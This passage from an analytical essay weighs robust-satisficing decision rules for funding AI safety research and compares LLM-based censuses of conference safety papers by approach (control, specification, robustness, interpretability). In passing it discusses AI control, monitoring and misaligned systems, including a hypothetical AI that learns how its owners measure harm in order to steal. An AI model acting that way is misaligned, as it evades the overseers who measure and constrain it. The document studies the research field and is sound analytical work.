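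Ben-Haim replies that info-gap analysis isn't local, because its sets usually expand without limit and it doesn't require the estimate to be correct. This answers the charge that the method considers only small errors, but it doesn't help the second programme, whose robustness stays at two years whether the funder considers the next 50 years or the next 500. Ben-Haim also cites theorems showing that, under particular conditions, changes that make a decision more robust also make it more likely to succeed. A funder would need some reason to think those conditions hold, which is hard to find when the estimate is a guess.

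The objection does little to weaken the case for C in the funding example, because C meets the standard at every value of p. It matters more when two options are close. If misuse stays twice as likely as slow change, A can tolerate an error of about 33.5 percentage points and B 32.5. If all the lost probability could go to misuse, where A does nothing, A could tolerate only 32.2, while B could still tolerate 32.5. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on a technical choice about which errors to consider, so a funder shouldn't rely on it.

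Sniedovich and Ben-Haim also disagree about whether the method is new. Maximin, a much older rule, chooses the option with the best worst case. If the funder had only A and B to choose from and thought p might be as low as 0.2, maximin would favour B, whose worst result is 28, over A, whose worst is about 21. Both fall short of the standard of 35, but with the 2:1 ratio A can withstand a slightly larger error before missing it, so robust satisficing favours A. Ben-Haim uses such cases to show that the rules differ. Sniedovich replies that info-gap is still a form of maximin, with the worst case defined as missing the standard. He is right mathematically, but in practice ordinary maximin requires people to set a limit on how wrong the forecast could be, whereas robust satisficing requires them to set the worst result they will accept.

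### Mogensen and Thorstad's assessment

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) assess robust satisficing as a norm for long-term policy. They focus on robust decision making, a version from the American research organisation RAND. Its users run a computer model many times under different assumptions and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of the resulting futures. In a climate study from 2000, for example, researchers compared carbon taxes with subsidies for new technology under 1,611 combinations of assumptions and found that using both could work better than a tax alone, but only under certain economic conditions.

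This version doesn't require searching outwards from one estimate, so it avoids much of Sniedovich's objection. But the funder has to decide how much weight to give each future, or each set of probabilities. Suppose the funder gives equal weight to every value of p from 0 to 1. C then meets the standard of 35 over the whole range, and A and B meet it over a little more than 60% of the range. Equal weights look very much like probabilities, though. If they are, the funder in effect believes that p is 0.5, and A again has the higher expected value, by about 47 to 42.

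Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer, which is that weights are probabilities only if exactly one item in the set is the true one. Some philosophers hold that vague evidence calls for a correspondingly vague belief, represented by a set of probability functions. No single function in the set is then the correct one, so a measure of how many functions favour an option isn't a probability. But this answer doesn't work for the more common practice of counting possible futures, because exactly one future will happen. It is also hard to reconcile with how supporters of robust methods usually describe probabilities, as "unknown", which suggests that there is a right answer they haven't found.

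Someone who values robustness could satisfice, but they could also choose the option that is best over the largest part of the range. Mogensen and Thorstad treat each set of probabilities as a voter. In the funding example, A gets the votes for every p above 0.44, or 56% of the total, and C gets the other 44%. If the funder lists two nearly identical versions of A and they split its votes evenly, each gets 28% and C wins, although the research hasn't changed. Under approval voting, each voter supports every option that is good enough. Listing A twice then makes no difference, because voters who approve of one version will normally approve of the other. This is a good argument for satisficing, since how finely a funder divides up the options is often arbitrary.

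This works only with a fixed standard. Users of robust decision making usually measure regret instead, which is how far an option falls short of the best available one. A new programme that scored 100 against misuse would raise C's regret in that future from zero to 55, even though C would do as much good as before. Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed standard is better suited to catastrophes, since runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

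They draw no firm conclusion. Approval voting may be better than counting first choices, but other voting methods might be better still, and some of them need no standard of "good enough". Robust satisficing also has no record of producing good results over many decades. Their argument makes it a reasonable rule for avoiding a clearly defined disaster, but gives weaker support for choosing C over A, because the 35-point line in the funding example doesn't mark a disaster.

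### Judging research by the harm it prevents

Supporters of an outcome-focused approach want to judge safety research by how much harm it prevents in the world, across a range of scenarios. A payments company could measure a new defence by how many forged invoices it blocks in a test, or by how much less money fraudsters steal after the company installs it. The second measure includes the effects of criminals changing tactics and staff ignoring warnings. Papers on AI safety rarely use such evidence from deployed systems.

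In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety research concentrates on what models could do and neglects what happens once people use them. They say that researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and that databases of AI incidents depend on what reporters choose to cover. They want more money for research on these questions.

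Outcomes are a good test of defences against frequent harms, such as fraud. They are much less useful for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a useless defence and a perfect one would have the same record, with no catastrophes. A funder who paid only for measured reductions in harm would move towards frequent, visible problems, even if others mattered more. To judge work on rarer dangers by outcomes, funders still have to rely on scenarios and on someone's estimate of how each programme would do in them.

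Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probability estimates of AI catastrophe. An insurer can use records of similar car accidents and a poker player knows the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither comparable past events nor a precise model. Their figures often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

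They favour societal resilience, including resilience to sudden advances in AI. They call many of the measures "no regret" policies, meaning they would help whatever happens with AI. These include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, building technical expertise in government and setting up early warning systems. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on releasing models openly. Nonproliferation fails badly if somebody steals a model or a rival learns to build one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) likewise criticises it for relying on a single chokepoint.

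Several weaker defences can stop more attacks than one stronger defence. A single barrier that stops 90% of attacks lets through 10%, while three barriers that each stop 60% let through only 6.4% (0.4³) if they fail independently. If all three depend on the same AI model, however, one flaw may defeat them together. Several barriers also need several organisations to act. According to Downes's commentary, the main objection to resilience that the 2026 essay considers is that far more people have to invest and cooperate than under nonproliferation.

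"No regret" is also a limited recommendation, because a policy can help in every future and still take money from something more useful. Programme B helps in every future, but half of A plus half of C does better in all of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open models doesn't clearly pass their own test for robust policy. They admit that promoting competition and open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Early warning systems and whistleblower protections are much better examples of robust policy, because they would help people discover that their forecast was wrong while they could still respond.

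### When one future dominates

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to invalidate calculations based on ordinary technology. It also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, such as hospitals choosing official software, when the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. One study it cites found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important users.

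If this is right, the funder should raise p and also reconsider C's score. C scores 40 for misaligned AI only if banks, hospitals and governments can do something useful about it. If they would have weeks to respond instead of years, the score might be 10. C's expected value would then fall from 41 to 20, and it would miss the standard even at the original forecast. The case for resilience as protection against every future therefore depends on whether it works in the worst one, and uncertainty about the probabilities doesn't settle that.

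Another reply is that the stakes matter as well as the probability. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Suppose the funder counts good done in the misaligned future ten times as much. A then has a higher expected value than C whenever p is above about 7%, instead of 44%, so someone who thinks misaligned AI is unlikely could still put everything into A.

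The case for putting all the money into programme A needs the multiplier, the probability and A's score of 90 to be roughly right, and all three are guesses. This is a better reason to keep some money in other programmes than Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that calculations with unlimited stakes tend to produce absurd conclusions. Their objection is fair when extinction is treated as infinitely bad, but it doesn't show that the right multiplier is one.

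*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) is a joint paper by contributors to *AI as Normal Technology* and to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project. It reports substantial agreement on near-term expectations and on policy priorities for the period before any strong artificial general intelligence. A funder can support those shared priorities now without deciding which side is right about the long run.

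### Worley's preference for missed chances

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, also starts from deep uncertainty but gives nearly opposite advice. Worley expects artificial general intelligence to bring either enormous benefits or an existential catastrophe, with little in between, and therefore argues that researchers should prefer rejecting an approach that would have worked to pursuing one that will fail unexpectedly.

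Suppose wrongly rejecting a safe design costs D, through delay, and wrongly trusting an unsafe one costs F. If q is the chance that the design is safe, people should use it only if:

q × D > (1 − q) × F, or q > F/(D + F)

If F is 99 times D, they should wait until they are more than 99% sure. A robust satisficer might accept a programme that does moderately well in most futures. But Worley thinks that moderate success hardly exists, and that a design that works in most futures is still unacceptable if people will trust it in the one where it fails.

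This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to switch on a very powerful system. It is less convincing as a rule for funding research, because a project that visibly fails wastes only money and time, and the danger comes from projects that seem to succeed. The rule also works only if rejecting a design delays the system. If a competitor will build it anyway, without any safety measures, a design with a 60% chance of working may be far better than none.

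Worley applies the rule to assumptions about whether moral facts exist and whether AI has a mind. He recommends building AI that stays open about moral facts. An AI that wrongly believed the Golden Rule to be a fact might stop Alice from eating cake because she wants nobody else to have any. An AI that stayed open could learn what people want and revise its view. The cautious assumption about minds seems to be that AI has none, because methods that deal only with algorithms and behaviour should still work if it has one. But Worley then decides that these methods will almost certainly fail because they select whatever looks aligned, and he recommends assuming that AI is conscious. This reversal is hard to justify, because people trying to influence a conscious AI's values would also keep the methods that appeared to work, and so would face the same problem.

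That problem includes the optimizer's curse, which affects funders too. If ten programmes are each worth 50 points and the estimates have typical errors of 10, the highest estimate will be about 65 on average, so a funder who picks that programme will get about 15 points less than expected. Worley points out that satisficing doesn't remove the curse. In this example, a funder who accepts any programme with an estimate above 55 will accept only overrated programmes. A funder who wants a real result of 35 should therefore require an estimate comfortably above 35, and C's 41 leaves little margin for error.

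## What the papers at machine learning conferences study

Counting papers can partly show whether safety researchers concentrate on control, specification or robustness, and conference papers are relatively easy to count. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at yearly conferences, and the leading machine learning conferences accept only 20% to 30% of submissions. In 2026, two groups each published a census of these papers. Both used a language model to classify every paper as about safety or not, based on its title and abstract.

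### How the two censuses work

One census covers 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its compilers wanted to help people decide which research to prioritise. They used the AI model DeepSeek V4 Flash to sort the papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class was for work on highly capable systems and on misalignment, and the model assigned each paper in it one of 17 topics. The compilers published the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check a doubtful case, but they gave no error rate.

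The other census, *Whose Safety?*, covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from the same three conferences, a fourth general one (AAAI), three on language processing and three on ethics. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro wanted to show that safety research ignores harm to Black people, not to compare control with specification. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. They think AI safety researchers repeat this mistake when deciding whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. They set out three expectations and the results that would contradict each, and all three expectations held. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

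Silva and Oduro concede that part of this result comes from their definitions. They classed research on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They therefore added checks that don't depend on this classification. In one, they found that only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the racial harm in safety terms.

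Their purpose gives little reason to distrust the topic counts, since their argument doesn't depend on how many papers cover red-teaming or alignment training. But they expected to find that safety researchers study models and neglect people, so their figures on evidence need closer scrutiny.

The censuses agree closely on how fast safety research has grown. The combined figures for 2021 and 2022 are arithmetic on the published totals.

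| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers, ten venues | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which meets late in the year. The three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, so adding NeurIPS would probably not change the 8.3% much.

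Because growth was so steep, totals for the whole period mostly reflect recent work. About 91% of the safety papers in the three-conference census date from 2024 or later, as do 85% of those in the ten-venue census. We therefore can't learn much from either total about what the field studied when MIRI was most active.

### How reliable the labels are

Silva and Oduro selected the safety papers in two stages. First, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash screened all the papers, with instructions to keep doubtful cases, which left 3,172 candidates. A variant of the same model then reassessed the candidates with a much longer prompt and removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

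To test the labels, they ran both stages again on samples of 400 and 454 papers, using Gemma 4, a model from a different family. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, with a κ of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety was more than a side note, but κ was only 0.46. Most candidate papers pass this second test, so two models that passed the same share at random would agree about 72% of the time. Silva and Oduro call this label their weakest. Another statistic, which works better when most papers get the same label, gives 0.79.

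One of the two then judged every disagreement personally. On the side-note question, the human agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases. At the screening stage, the human agreed with it in only 12 of 30, and all 18 errors were papers that the model should have dropped, which the second stage is meant to catch. No second person checked these judgements, and nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any errors they shared went undetected.

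The most useful test for the split between control, specification and robustness is how often the models agreed on a paper's topic. They agreed 85% of the time, with a κ of 0.83, which is good, but the test used seven broad groups rather than the 19 separate topics. One group contains exactly the two topics that the sorting rule counts as robustness, so the robustness total is fairly reliable. The control topics are spread over two groups, with AI control and safeguards placed alongside tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring alongside interpretability. The models could therefore agree on every paper's group and still disagree about which papers belong to control.

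### The papers sorted by approach

The next table applies the sorting rule to both censuses. The sums and percentages are calculated from the published topic counts, and neither group of researchers sorted its papers this way.

| Class | Topics, in the order added | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten venues, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | AI control, monitoring, safeguards | 9 + 53 + 199 = 261 (11%) | 2 + 18 + 124 = 144 (7%) |
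| Specification | Alignment training, scalable oversight, agent foundations | 457 + 164 + 27 = 648 (28%) | 398 + 113 + 37 = 548 (25%) |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness, red-teaming | 298 + 286 = 584 (25%) | 127 + 422 = 549 (25%) |
| Interpretability | Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Other | Everything else | 178 (8%) | 180 (8%) |
| Total | | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Control is the smallest of the three approaches in both censuses, and most control papers are about safeguards. If safeguards count as robustness instead, control falls to 62 papers (about 3%) in the three-conference census and 20 (about 1%) in the ten-venue census. Only nine papers in the three-conference census and two in the ten-venue census are about AI control proper.

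These papers do not support the complaint that alignment research leans too far towards control if "control" means AI control. A broader definition gives the complaint more support. If the control class also included scalable oversight and alignment training, as Ji and colleagues' notion of controllability suggests, it would rise to 38% of papers in the three-conference census and 30% in the ten-venue census. These figures are upper limits, because that notion covers training on human feedback, which not all alignment training uses.

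Specification is larger, but little of it is the mathematical work that critics have in mind. Alignment training makes up about 70% of specification papers in both censuses. Agent foundations, the kind of theory MIRI pursued, makes up 1.2% of all safety papers at the three conferences and 1.7% at the ten venues.

The small share for agent foundations is good evidence against the claim that safety researchers at conferences mostly study idealised agents, but it is weak evidence about formal proof in general. Silva and Oduro's model recorded whether a paper used formal theory or rested on a proof, but they don't report how many did. They also put verification under reliability, outside the safety class, so papers that prove things about neural networks may be fairly common at these conferences and still be missing from the table.

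The robustness shares in the two censuses match to within a tenth of a percentage point, but the split within robustness differs. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming are about equal in the three-conference census, whereas red-teaming is more than three times as large as adversarial robustness in the ten-venue census. A paper that attacks a chatbot and then trains it to resist the attack could belong to either topic, so the censuses may divide the two topics differently. Silva and Oduro also classified papers on the robustness of narrow image-recognition models under reliability. The combined robustness share is a safer guide than the share for either topic alone.

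Most of the remaining difference between the two censuses comes from interpretability. Without interpretability papers, specification makes up 39% of the rest in both censuses, while control makes up 16% in the three-conference census and 10% in the ten-venue one. One likely reason for the gap in control is that the three-conference census includes 2026, when 43% of its safety papers appeared, and its compilers report that monitoring was among the topics that grew from almost nothing.

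The names of Silva and Oduro's groups can suggest that many more papers study AI control than actually do. "Capability Control & Unlearning" sounds like Bostrom's capability control, but all 398 papers in that group are about alignment training. Another group, "Robustness, Defense & Systemic Control", contains only papers on adversarial robustness and red-teaming. The groups with "control" in their names contain 947 papers, or 43% of the total, and none of these papers has AI control as its main topic. The two papers that do are in a group named after threat modelling and evaluations.

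Neither census has a separate topic for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. A method that removes a model's knowledge of how to produce a nerve agent limits what the model can do, so it arguably belongs to control. If the classifier labeled such papers as alignment training, the control class is somewhat too small.

### How the mix of topics changed

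*Whose Safety?* reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of papers on this kind of theory changed little, from six to about eight, while the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. Because the 2020 total was so small, one paper more or less would have changed that year's share by about three percentage points.

The conference figures show that almost none of the newcomers took up theory, but not that researchers abandoned it. This fits Wentworth's account of the field and his critics' account equally well. It also fits the simpler explanation that most people who submit to machine learning conferences work on machine learning.

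Interpretability and monitoring fell from 56% of safety papers to 33% over the same years, again from a very small base (19 papers in 2020, about 417 in 2025). Silva and Oduro describe the change as a move from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. The groups they count as "attacking and constraining" grew from 18% to 60%, but these include red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training, so the rise is spread over robustness, control and specification.

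In the three-conference census, by contrast, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. Both accounts can be true, because much early work on adversarial robustness concerned image classifiers, a subject Silva and Oduro exclude from safety research. Excluding those papers would make interpretability look larger. There were so few papers a year before 2023 that including or excluding one borderline subject can change which topic ranks first.

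A keyword count shows much slower growth in safety research. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched titles and abstracts at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences, and found about 600 safety-related papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. The share rose by about a third, whereas in the three-conference census it rose sixfold over the same period, from 1.0% to 6.1%. The search covered discrimination, toxic language and factual errors, which many researchers were already studying before ChatGPT. The rapid growth has been in research on the safety of advanced models and in researchers' willingness to describe their work that way.

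### What kinds of evidence the papers use

Critics who favour an outcome-focused approach want researchers to measure harm in the world. *Whose Safety?* is more useful on this question than the other census, because Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence mentioned in each abstract. A paper can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
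|---|---|---|
| Scores from automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of what happens inside a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Designing attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Auditing a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only about 17 of the 2,182 safety papers have evidence from deployed systems. A company's actual losses to fraud would count as such evidence, whereas the number of forged invoices that a defence blocks in a test would be an automated metric.

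This result is the best support in either census for the critics, particularly for Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. The 0.8% is very low even if the classifier missed half the cases. Silva and Oduro had a stake in this result, which was one of the three they expected, but the gap between 94% and 1% is far too wide for a somewhat slanted prompt to explain.

Few safety papers study deployed AI systems, partly for practical reasons. Companies hold most of the data on how people use these systems and seldom share it with university researchers. Someone studying a danger that doesn't exist yet has no deployed system to examine. But even in ethics, a field with a tradition of studying real systems, fewer than one paper in 20 draws on a deployed one, so part of the problem is what machine learning conferences reward.

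Silva and Oduro also recorded whether an abstract mentions any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. Only 246 safety papers did (11.3%), compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. The proportion hardly changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25. It varies a lot by topic:

- 2% of interpretability papers
- 5% of scalable oversight papers
- 8% of safeguards papers
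- 17% of alignment training papers
- 22% of red-teaming papers
- 46% of papers on auditing

The 11% figure shows how few safety abstracts name people whom AI already hurts. Silva and Oduro didn't count a mention of catastrophic risk alone, or of "harmful content" in general, so a paper whose whole purpose is to stop an AI from killing people could count as not mentioning harm to people. The figure doesn't show that the researchers who wrote the other 89% are indifferent to consequences, though 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind.

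Neither census provides information on robust strategies or satisficing. A paper on quantilizers would probably fall under alignment training or agent foundations. A paper on robust planning would probably fall under strategy and forecasting, which has eight papers in the three-conference census and six in the other. The 25% of papers on robustness are about robust models rather than robust plans.

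### Why the censuses agree

Two studies that arrive at nearly the same shares look like strong confirmation of each other. They are much less independent than they seem.

The two censuses cover mostly the same papers. Both include the roughly 41,000 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS published between 2020 and 2025, which make up 59% of the ten-venue census, *Whose Safety?*, and 74% of the three-conference one. Their categories are also nearly the same. *Whose Safety?* includes all 17 topics from the three-conference census and adds two, on audits and on evaluations of harm and trustworthiness. The four main classes have almost identical names. If their definition of safety is too narrow, both censuses have the same flaw. Silva and Oduro chose their definition deliberately, and found it narrower than the one used in *Mind the Gap!*, an earlier classification of overlapping venues.

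Both censuses also rely on DeepSeek models, which probably make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened substantially more often if the models came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. It was also more common among accurate models, so replacing DeepSeek with a better model from another company would not entirely solve the problem.

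Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. They tested ten language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. As a result, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives nearly the same figure. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent judges:

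n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

For two judges with the same correlation, the result is about 1.7. With a correlation of 0.5, which is possible for two versions of one model, the result would be 1.3. Neither study tested models on sorting papers by topic, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the two censuses should probably count as not much more than one.

The agreement shows that the shares don't depend on the wording of one prompt or on an accident in one group's data, but it can't show that the model was right to call a paper "safety" or identified its subject correctly. For that, Silva and Oduro's test with Gemma 4 is better evidence than the other census, and a test in which several people independently read a few hundred papers would be better still.

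### What conferences leave out

Both censuses miss blog posts, company reports, journals and workshops. Silva and Oduro also left out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Researchers who build tests for dangerous capabilities often submit to those tracks, which may be one reason the ten-venue census has only 11 papers on such tests.

The omissions matter a great deal for control. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, which includes work from outside conferences, lists 22 papers on control, 17 on monitoring a model's written reasoning and six on safeguards. AI control proper makes up about half of these 45 papers, but only about 3% of the control class in the three-conference census, where safeguards make up three quarters. People who work on AI control evidently publish mostly elsewhere, so the counts of nine and two papers are poor measures of attention to the subject.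 Still, adding all 22 papers to the three-conference census would bring AI control to only 31 papers, or 1.3% of the total.

Theory was also published outside the conferences. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes a collection of alignment writing with 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites. A post can be a few paragraphs long, so these counts don't show how much of the research was on the forum. But the three-conference census has only 66 safety papers up to the end of 2021, and it leaves out nearly everything that MIRI and its critics were arguing about. The small share for agent foundations may therefore understate how much theory the wider field produced in those years, perhaps by a lot.

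More recent preprints are plentiful and easier to find. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* describes how a newcomer to the field built a database that now holds close to 4,000 papers. The newcomer started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's model Claude to pick out those that were clearly about safety. The database over-represents the topics of the first 350 papers and under-represents work that isn't on arXiv, so topic shares calculated from it would also be biased. Its creator thinks most of the papers are not substantive and were written to build academic careers, an opinion that counting topics can't test.

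People who follow only the forums can miss much of the safety research on current methods. *you should go to ml conferences* guesses that conferences offer two or three times as much of it as other sources. This is a personal impression, but the censuses make it plausible, since ICLR and ICML alone published 999 safety papers in 2026. Most of that work aims to make today's models well behaved, resistant to attack and explainable, and a critic who knows the field from essays about superintelligence could easily overlook it.

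## How the count changes with the definition of safety

Both conference censuses count a paper as safety research only if it concerns highly capable AI systems or misalignment. Some researchers define safety more broadly and would include a method that helps a small image classifier recognize blurry photographs. A broader definition adds far more papers of some kinds than of others, so it can change the shares of control, specification and robustness.

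### Papers that move when the definition changes

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) defines safety broadly. Roytburg and Miller studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one of the two groups. They collected papers by searching 102,329 conference publications from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety terms include "loss of control" and "corrigibility", but also "out-of-distribution", "formal verification" and "testing".

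When Roytburg and Miller tested this search on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, it caught 91% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%. They therefore gave the 11,831 matching papers to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept 6,442. Its instructions defined safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. Two people checked 120 of its decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. The two people agreed with each other on 111, and Roytburg and Miller report this proportion, 0.925, as Cohen's κ, although it isn't corrected for agreement by chance.

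In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers with their own data and compared the labels. Roytburg and Miller had labeled 1,882 of the matched papers as safety. The narrower screen divided those 1,882 as follows, with paper counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Class in the narrower screen | Papers | Share | What the rules send there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 514 | 27.3% | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems |
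| Reliability | 583 | 31.0% | Robustness of narrow models, uncertainty estimates, explanations of a model's decisions |
| General machine learning | 604 | 32.1% | Work on performance or efficiency, even if it uses words such as "safe" |
| Ethics | 181 | 9.6% | Social bias in language models, training methods that protect privacy |

The narrow definition usually moves a paper from safety to reliability because of the kind of system it studies. Suppose one paper is about protecting a program that only reads scanned invoices from doctored images, and another is about protecting an AI agent with access to a company's bank account from hidden instructions. Both are robustness research, but the narrow definition counts only the second as safety. This suits Silva and Oduro's aim of keeping ordinary gains in reliability out of the safety class, though a company could lose the same amount of money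 from either failure.

Most of the papers that move to general machine learning have only their vocabulary in common with safety research. Silva and Oduro give the example of conservative reinforcement learning, in which a system typically learns from old records and is designed to underrate actions that seldom appear in them. This avoids bad guesses, but researchers often do it just to get better results from limited data.

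The narrow definition includes interpretability research more readily than robustness research. General insight into how models represent things or reason counts as safety even if the researchers studied a toy model, whereas robustness research on a toy model would usually count as reliability. This difference probably accounts for part of interpretability's large share in the censuses.

The 27.3% comes from the first stage of Silva and Oduro's classification. The second stage removed 31% of all safety candidates. If it removed the same share of the 27.3%, about 19% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers would remain.

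Suppose the 514 shared papers have the same mix of topics as the ten-venue census, with 25% on robustness and 7% on control. Suppose also that half of the 583 reliability papers are about robustness and none are about control. Adding the reliability papers to the shared papers raises robustness to 38% and lowers control to 3%. Adding the 604 general papers as well could raise control's share, because some researchers count cautious reinforcement learning as a form of control. If more than about 13% of the general papers counted as control, its share would rise above 7% again.

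These differences don't show up in the totals. Papers that matched only safety terms make up 2.8% of Roytburg and Miller's collection, and safety papers make up 3.1% of Silva and Oduro's. The totals are similar partly because of which publications each pair happened to collect. Roytburg and Miller's broad count also misses many papers that Silva and Oduro's narrow count includes. Of Silva and Oduro's 3,172 safety candidates, only about 680 appear among the papers Roytburg and Miller matched. One reason is that Roytburg and Miller had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, and 2025 was the busiest year in the narrow count. Another may be that their search terms don't include "unlearning".

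### Counting labels instead of papers

The field can also be defined by who works in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences. Because there is no major peer-reviewed conference only for safety, they extended an earlier collection of safety papers with work from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including MIRI, Redwood Research and Google DeepMind. This adds preprints that the conference censuses miss.

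Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection also includes papers that few people would call safety research. One is *Consistency Models*, an OpenAI paper on generating images quickly, which they cite under the risk of malicious deepfakes. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, it would almost certainly count as general machine learning.

One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels for the methods it proposes or studies. Nobody checked these labels independently. The table counts the labels from the safety list, which the researcher could also give to ethics papers.

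| Group of methods | Labels | Share | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and adversarial resilience | 944 | 25% | Generalising to unfamiliar data (217) |
| Monitoring, detection and evaluation | 559 | 15% | Benchmarks and test environments (177) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 526 | 14% | Automated interpretability (119) |
| Reward modelling and learning | 471 | 12% | Learning human values as a reward (122) |
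| Forecasting and metascience | 393 | 10% | Science of evaluations (203) |
| Theoretical foundations | 348 | 9% | Mathematics of machine learning and agents (145) |
| Safe deployment engineering | 290 | 8% | Real-world deployment and testing (60) |
| Safety control and capability containment | 282 | 7% | Constrained and risk-averse reinforcement learning (97) |
| Total | 3,813 | | |

The number of labels can exceed the number of papers, because one paper can have up to three robustness labels. The 944 robustness labels must therefore come from at least 315 papers, while the 282 control labels come from at most 282. So robustness, as defined here, has more papers than control.

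The real gap between robustness and control is much wider. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that 95.4% of the papers barely engage with the other field. About 680 of these roughly 3,370 papers (20.19%) address robustness, more than twice the largest possible number for control.

### What the labels call control and robustness

The most common control label is for constrained and risk-averse reinforcement learning. A constrained system maximizes reward while keeping some measure of harm within a set limit. For example, a payments system might collect early-payment discounts as long as the chance of an overdraft stays below 1%. A risk-averse system gives bad outcomes more weight than an average would. These methods help with a system that is learning its job honestly, but they offer little protection against one that tries to steal and has learned how its owners measure harm, which is the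 case AI control is meant for.

The boundary between control and robustness is also unclear, because robustness has its own label for "robust and risk-averse RL", with 105 uses, and similar papers could be counted in either group. Moving the 97 similar control labels to robustness would leave control with 185. Moving the 105 robustness labels to control would give control 387, still less than half of robustness's remaining total.

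Robustness is also a broad category here, including 124 labels for learning from less data and related techniques, and 78 for working with limited memory or computing power. Most of its labels concern unfamiliar or noisy conditions. Only about 212 are for adversarial training, hidden backdoors and other defences against hostile inputs, whereas the robustness class in the conference censuses is mainly about attacks. So it is mostly a coincidence that robustness gets 25% in all three counts.

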